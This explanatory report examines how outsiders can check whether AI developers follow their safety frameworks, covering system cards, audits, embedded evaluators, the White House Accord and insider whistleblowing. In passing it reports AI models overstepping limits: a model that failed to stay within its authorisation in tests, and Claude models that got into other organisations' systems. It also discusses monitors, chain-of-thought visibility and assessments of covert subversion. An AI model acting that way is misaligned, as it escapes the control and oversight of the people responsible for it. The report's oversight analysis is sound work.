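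Both sides can cite the framework. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model rated High for cyber, and that entry contains no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column explains the danger, which is that a model able to get past OpenAI's monitoring or isolation would make every other risk harder to track. That explanation includes the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which OpenAI reads as limiting the requirement to models that also have that capability.

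Another passage gives the Midas Project weaker support. The entry for long-range autonomy in a separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories", and GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cyber. But the column is headed "Potential response", so OpenAI could reply that the entry describes a possible step rather than a duty.

The Midas Project still has the better case on the policy's wording, mainly because of the table of thresholds. Even if OpenAI broke its rule, GPT-5.3-Codex could have been harmless. OpenAI could also have acted in good faith, since the drafter may have meant the explanation to limit the duty and failed to say so.

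The dispute does not arise for Astra, because OpenAI accepted that the framework required safeguards even for internal use. It monitors the model for misalignment both inside and outside the company. But OpenAI attributed the requirement to Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". The same dispute could therefore arise over a future model that OpenAI considers good at hacking but not autonomous, unless the company rewrites the rule.

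### Short tests and late cards

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing employees, that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the system card in August, almost three months after the release. A week of testing breaks a policy only if the policy sets a longer minimum, so it helps to check whether the policy has a rule on duration.

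OpenAI now publishes its main system card on the day it releases a model, as it did with Astra, but some testers are still short of time. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra's behaviour when it works as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI deserves credit for including this in the card, so that readers know the question is still open.

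In March 2025, Google made available an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the AI summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The disagreement was partly about whether giving the public access to an experimental model counts as a release, which it clearly does for anyone who can use the model.

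Google described its safety tests for Gemini 3 Pro, but Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that it often mentioned a test without giving the result. He found the same fault in parts of Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5, which was about 150 pages. A card published on time can therefore still leave readers unable to match a requirement to a result.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until a card appeared about six weeks later. It has published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1 that November.

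Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, at least four days after the system card. This delay is much shorter than the others, but it also leaves open whether the people who approved the release had read the finished report first.

A late card is weak evidence that the tests were late, because a company can finish testing and be slow to write it up. But customers still use the model for weeks without the information in the card. Dated test results would let a company show that it had tested on time.

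### When a process seems to have stopped something

In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up sales because the model failed a safety test. Because that decision was expensive, it is better evidence of a working process than any statement in a policy.

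Outsiders can see whether the model went on sale on schedule, but not the tests, the score it needed, or who made the decision. A company might also drop a model for commercial or technical reasons and gladly let people think it was being careful. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI did this, but good news about a company should be treated with as much scepticism as bad news.

It is also unclear whether the formal process stopped the model's release. The framework has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cyber and self-improvement, but none for whether a model obeys limits. The framework may have applied indirectly, because it requires safeguards against misalignment for a model with Critical cyber abilities, and those safeguards are harder to rely on if the model ignores its limits. Or executives may have seen the results and decided not to release it. That would be to their credit, but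 it would not show that the process would stop the next model if other executives felt differently.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive cybersecurity work because of the model's cyber abilities, but said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The restriction therefore doesn't count as a case of the policy preventing a general release.

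OpenAI's pauses in August are similar. The company says they caused great cost and delay, and it gives the date it restarted the large run. Outsiders can't see a training run stop, so for now they have only OpenAI's word for the dates. Computing logs would confirm the dates, and an outside assessor could check the logs without publishing them.

The best public check on a shelved release may come when the company releases a successor. If OpenAI releases a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, its system card should name the test that Astra failed and give both models' scores, so that the public can see what OpenAI fixed. If OpenAI has dropped the test or changed the pass mark, readers should ask why.

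### Scoring many companies at once

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried a broader check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They examined 16 companies that had agreed to eight commitments, first announced in 2023, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

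OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that met the rubric. A company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as one that leaves its models unprotected, and the secure company could raise its score by publicly describing what it already does. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much of a company's adherence outsiders can see. Some secrecy about security is justified, but a company can usually say that an outside firm has checked its defences without explaining how they work.

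The commitments were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them. Another team could reasonably have chosen different criteria and ranked the companies differently. A score from 2025 also can't show how OpenAI handled Astra a year later, or whether it halted the training it had promised to halt.

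## Letting outside examiners in

Outsiders could confirm only one of the eight things that OpenAI's framework called for with GPT-6 Astra. To check most of the others, an outside examiner would have to read the company's internal records, such as those showing when it specified its Critical standard. In 2026, several developers agreed to let examiners in, on very different terms.

### Four kinds of examination

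Most outside examiners so far have tested a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for long-range autonomy, deception and offensive cyber abilities, among other things. Examiners give the model tasks and study what it does. They may find a dangerous ability the company missed, or a safeguard that fails, which is evidence about whether the company's safety process works. But they learn very little about whether the company followed that process, because a company that skipped every review can still produce a harmless model.

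Test results also may not apply outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was "very difficult" to make results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when testers evaluate several models working together instead of one, because more things can affect the result.

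Other examiners review a company's report about itself, as METR did with Anthropic's Risk Reports. They can explain what the process requires and say whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. But if they have only the report, their review will have the same omissions. Anthropic's February risk rating overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models, and a reviewer with no other source would have had trouble noticing.

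An embedded assessor can check a company's report against evidence from inside the company. With enough access, an assessor could use OpenAI's alert logs to check whether staff followed the 30-minute rule, and attempt a few forbidden actions to test whether the monitors detect them. But if the agreement covers only one training run, the assessor can't tell the public whether the company followed its rules when it released a different model.

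A full audit uses non-public evidence to check the whole company's claims and practices against a standard. It can address all five questions about a process, but an auditor can only say whether the company meets the standard, not whether the standard is strict enough.

| Examination | Does the process exist? | What does it require? | Did the company follow it? | Does it work? | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
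| Testing a finished model | Shows only that a test took place | No | No | Partly, for that model's safeguards | Can show that it is not |
| Reviewing the company's report | On paper | Yes | By the company's account | Partly, from the company's data | Can test the company's argument |
| Working inside the company | Yes, within the agreed scope | Yes, within the scope | Yes, within the scope | Yes, within the scope | Partly |
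| Full audit | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a stated level of confidence | Yes, with a stated level of confidence | Only as measured by the standard |

### How sure an auditor can be

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist. In such an audit, a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards.

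Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose as assessors ten months later. They know assessment work well, but they also stand to benefit from more of it.

One proposal is for auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate report on one part can still mislead. An auditor might approve the flagship model and miss an internal version with wider permissions. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, such as a chatbot and tools that let it act for hours. The public product may be secure while the files containing the model are on a poorly protected server.

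The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for grading how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its cost figures are rough estimates by its authors.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between the documents and what staff do; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
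| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; decision records, past incidents, samples of logs; interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results and broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The models in full; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
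| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

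Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if the industry invested in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought they might be in 2027 with enough investment.

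The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for anyone who wants to know whether a company follows its own rules. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rerun some of its tests and read its release checklists and decision records, so they could confirm that the company followed its release rules for a particular model. An AAL-2 audit could answer several open questions about Astra.

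AAL-2 relies on samples, so it matters who picks them. Suppose a company made 100 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who reads 20 records at random has about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. Reading 45 would raise the chance to about 95%. If the company picks the 20 records, the chance could be zero.

A million dollars is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions, but qualified assessors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. These organisations also lacked shared technical standards and designed their studies inconsistently, so one company's results are hard to compare with another's.

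### The pledges of September 2026

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI to test the company's system for monitoring its models, in addition to their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

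On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Taken literally, that is a lot of access, since employees can usually read internal messages and question any colleague.

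Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They could then verify that the company "is keeping its safety commitments", which outsiders find hardest to check. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

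Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture will work with other developers.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about evaluators' independence. Its minimum conditions, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's pay should not depend on what it finds. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have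 a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is easier to defend, because METR uses its own money and doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public, which makes it a more convincing examiner than a business partner. Tom's Guide reported that METR was also investigating the incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems.

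Support for embedded evaluators extended beyond the two companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, AFP reports. Later that month, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House committing them to some form of outside assessment.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its programme. All four study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needed.

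The table compares these agreements with the earlier ones. "Unclear" marks terms that the announcements and press coverage leave open.

| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Access to staff | Control over publication | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The monitoring system | Three weeks | Some technical staff | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the assessors could not disclose it | METR's own; Redwood's unclear |
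| Accenture at Anthropic | Model tests, alignment and safeguards | Investment planned over five years | Direct, like an employee's | Unsettled in September | Anthropic pays |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk reviews and incidents | Unclear | Employee-level | METR decides, subject to limited redactions | METR's own |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information | Unclear |
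| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a test of monitors under discussion | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI can redact confidential information | METR's own |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing about internal-only models | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training from the model's internal workings | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Will publish lessons, but mainly reports to OpenAI | Unclear |

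Apollo's assignment is the most clearly defined. Six of its staff will check four claims, each of which the evidence could disprove: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Under the publication terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not freely do after their summer pilot.

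Apollo faces a stricter rule about what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It has to establish the fact independently or ask OpenAI for a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and readers would learn something from a refusal. But the rule also lets OpenAI know what its staff have been saying, which could make them less willing to talk.

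### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Many safety researchers said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement confirms that OpenAI selects the interviewees.

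Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she said that employees help assessors because "they tell you what you're missing." When contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem quietly would probably give up at that point.

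METR's scope is also narrower than it wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of ways a developer's AI agents might misbehave, ideally with the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee doing similar research would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities, but only for one training run and with the agreed access.

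Some of the criticism came from two people who had seen the negotiations, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who were among three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Their description fits the published terms, though both men may well resent being fired.

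OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

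OpenAI is right that standards are missing, as Anthropic had said in September. But Altman made his promise without waiting for standards, and the ordinary meaning of "employee-like access" is clear enough to rule out a list of approved colleagues. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. This fear is reasonable, and an internal messaging system also contains private matters unrelated to safety. However, OpenAI dealt with the risk of leaks during the summer by keeping its devices on the premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar measures, including letting only a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material. These measures restrict what assessors can take out of the building without restricting whom they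 can question.

Zvi praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and was glad the work was happening, but he noted that none of the four assignments covers whether the company keeps its safety commitments. That may be the biggest gap for someone who wants to know whether OpenAI follows its own framework. The assignments mostly concern whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its tests and monitors would detect it. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to checking the commitments, because OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions.

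In Brundage and colleagues' terms, OpenAI is offering some of the technical access of an AAL-2 audit, but not the broad look at how the company makes decisions. So Apollo could do excellent work and still be unable to say whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed Astra before its release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between the pledges and OpenAI's agreements, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers:

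1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

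This structure is sensible because each layer can catch mistakes in the one before it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. But the external auditor only has to check that the controls work as the company intends, so a company that sets modest goals for its controls could pass.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, sets no detailed standards for the audits, and names no auditors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a light approach that the president characterised as "self-policing". The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law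 later.

The companies gave the Accord its first deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
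| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The promise about the board committee is the weakest of the four, because the companies only "aim to" keep it. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, since a company could hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. Because these standards are "internal", the company might also write them itself.

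OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, so it may argue that it has already met the auditor deadline. The fairness of that argument depends partly on whether four limited assessments are equivalent to having an auditor who monitors model safety. In January, the easiest thing to check will be whether each of the six companies has named its auditor. Outsiders should then ask for the contract's scope and the rules on publication.

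### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Employee-level access does not guarantee an honest audit. Arthur Andersen was the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating profits. Andersen's staff had offices in Enron's building and saw much of its business, and the firm approved Enron's accounts. Andersen later said Enron had withheld important facts about one partnership, but some of Andersen's own experts had objected to other parts of the accounting.

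Andersen had a financial reason not to press its objections. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had refused to approve the accounts.

Brundage and colleagues use Enron to illustrate the risk of an auditor earning most of its revenue from a few large clients, but the $52 million Enron paid Andersen was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. That is well below the 10% or 15% that other industries often treat as a threat to independence. However, the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it heavily, and they made most of the decisions. A limit on one client's share of the whole firm's revenue would not have caught this.

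Accenture would pass a revenue test just as easily. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Faculty, which does the evaluating, could depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture, its parent company, does. Outsiders would therefore learn more from knowing whether the evaluators' pay and promotion depend on keeping Anthropic happy, and whether Accenture's consultants have any say over their work.

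Anthropic accepts that paying the evaluator directly is not a good long-term arrangement and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under their scheme, an AAL-3 audit already requires someone other than the audited company to pay. They also want auditors to keep consulting separate from auditing, and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it examines.

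An assessor that takes no money from AI companies can still have ties to them. METR says it accepts no funding from the companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its connections to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such connections are hard to avoid in a field this small. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but this rule doesn't cover friendships or hopes of a future job.

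OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Zvi relays. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their training, and Zvi thinks the assignment looks a lot like contract work. The public should probably treat Goodfire's work as technical help, not as a check on OpenAI.

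Andersen's record also shows why a company should not choose its own examiners. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. OpenAI's power to approve members of an assessment team could have the same effect without a complaint, because an assessor that wants access can leave out the staff most likely to object.

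After Enron's collapse, Congress made the audit committee of a public company's board responsible for hiring the company's auditor. It also restricted the consulting that auditors could do for their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The reforms reduced conflicts of interest in financial auditing, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some remain. The Accord adopts part of this model by sending auditors' reports to a board committee, but leaves open who picks the auditor.

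Even an independently funded assessor needs a developer's permission to examine it. There are only a few frontier developers, and one that dislikes a report can decline to renew the assessor's access agreement. METR would be harder to exclude than most assessors, because journalists would notice and ask why. Contracts that guarantee access for several years, whatever the assessor finds, would protect less famous organisations too.

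Examiners described as "independent" do not all control what they publish. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic without asking permission, while Transluce cannot publish its results for OpenAI's internal-only models. Those models may be the company's most capable, and the public has no other way to learn about them. Even if the public cannot see the results, a regulator or the board's safety committee could receive them in full.

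Brundage and colleagues think that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Apollo has made a milder promise, to list the questions it could not assess. Readers of its reports should turn to that list first. For example, if Apollo could not determine whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, a headline finding of no evidence of subversion would be true but mean very little.

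## What employees can reveal and what stops them

Outside examiners tend to find the problems they know to look for, but an employee may already know that a test ended two days early or that a manager approved an exception to the company's own rules. The public learned from OpenAI's staff that the tests of GPT-4o were rushed, and could not have learned this from the system card.

Some incidents become public only because insiders talk. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. Executives told the staff and the board, but the public didn't find out until The New York Times reported the breach more than a year later.

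Outsiders see even less of the objections that managers overrule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

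Most employees see only part of a company. Someone who watched a test end early may not know that another team repeated it a week later.

### How to weigh an insider's account

The reliability of an account depends first on whether the speaker was present. The two employees could say what the executives answered, but their account reached the public through a letter that cites a newspaper. Each retelling could have lost a detail, such as which models the employees meant.

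Dated documents are better evidence than memory. After an attack, people can easily remember their earlier doubts as clearer than they were, and an email from before July would show what the employees said at the time. But the person who leaks an email chooses which one to leak, so a reader should ask for the whole thread, including any replies.

Former employees who speak about a company may resent it, own its shares or work for a rival, and some believe AI could kill everyone. These motives are reasons to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false. Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere but can still be wrong about what happened in a meeting they did not attend.

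Evidence corroborates a claim only if it comes from an independent source. Several accounts of Sam Altman's conduct may go back to Mira Murati, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts. The employees' warning about monitoring has better support, because OpenAI conceded in an August announcement that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. This admission supports what the employees said about the gap, but not what the executives said about shipping on time.

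Finally, the company should have a chance to answer a specific question. According to the House letter, OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter did not mention the warnings. How much that matters depends on what the earlier letter asked. For now, an outsider can be fairly confident that OpenAI had a gap in its monitoring, but less confident about how the executives responded to the warning.

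When a few executives make a decision in private, the fact that no employee has spoken out is very weak evidence that the decision followed the company's rules. Suppose 50 employees know about a skipped test, and each has a 2% chance of speaking publicly. If they decide independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will speak. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the figure falls to about 39%. If only five people know, it is under 10%, even if each still has a 2% chance of speaking.

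### Contracts, money and lawful dangers

Two kinds of contract can keep employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement bars them from revealing the company's secrets, which is reasonable when the secret is a model's design or a method for getting past its safeguards. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if they use only public facts, and is much harder to justify when the criticism is about safety.

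OpenAI used to back non-disparagement agreements with a threat to employees' equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he expected refusing to cost him nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

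OpenAI backed down after Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Altman said he had not known about the power to take back equity. Vox then published company documents that included this power and had his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

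The change removed the worst threat, but confidentiality agreements remain. Employees can still lose money by speaking out, because a scandal could lower the value of their shares.

Another obstacle is that a dangerous decision may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. For example, if no law requires more than a week of testing, an engineer who thinks a week is too short has no violation to report.

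Fear of dismissal deters employees from speaking up even when nobody intends to punish them. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections, and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither can most of her former colleagues, who still have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

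### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the firings. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Reading this reasoning is one of the best ways to catch a model misbehaving. In the summer of 2026, people at several companies were discussing new designs in which models would write down less of it.

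Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff met the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at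 the same time and fired them.

The table sets out the reasons that each of them reports hearing, with the replies from both sides.

| | Reason given, by the employee's account | Employee's reply | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; contact with an outsider through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
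| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups; disappearing messages | He never shared the company's intellectual property | The same |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove the access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

The three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information policies (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not list the violations.

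On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee and other advisory groups. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and said the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. Zvi quotes a further request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

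OpenAI's research leaders responded the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors.

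Balesni had worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But METR was one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November.

In their letter of 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any.

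### What outsiders can conclude about the firings

The researchers deny sharing confidential information, but Korbak acknowledges that he used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt, and OpenAI says it had not approved this. Korbak could therefore have broken a rule about communication channels without revealing confidential information. To judge how serious any violation was, an outsider would need to know what the rule said and whether OpenAI usually enforced it.

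Greenblatt told the Journal that he was not the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information. If this is true, it removes the reason for suspecting the three of helping to cause that leak, but it does not show whether they sent him confidential material. The missing messages don't show this either, because people use disappearing messages to protect sensitive conversations as well as to hide leaks.

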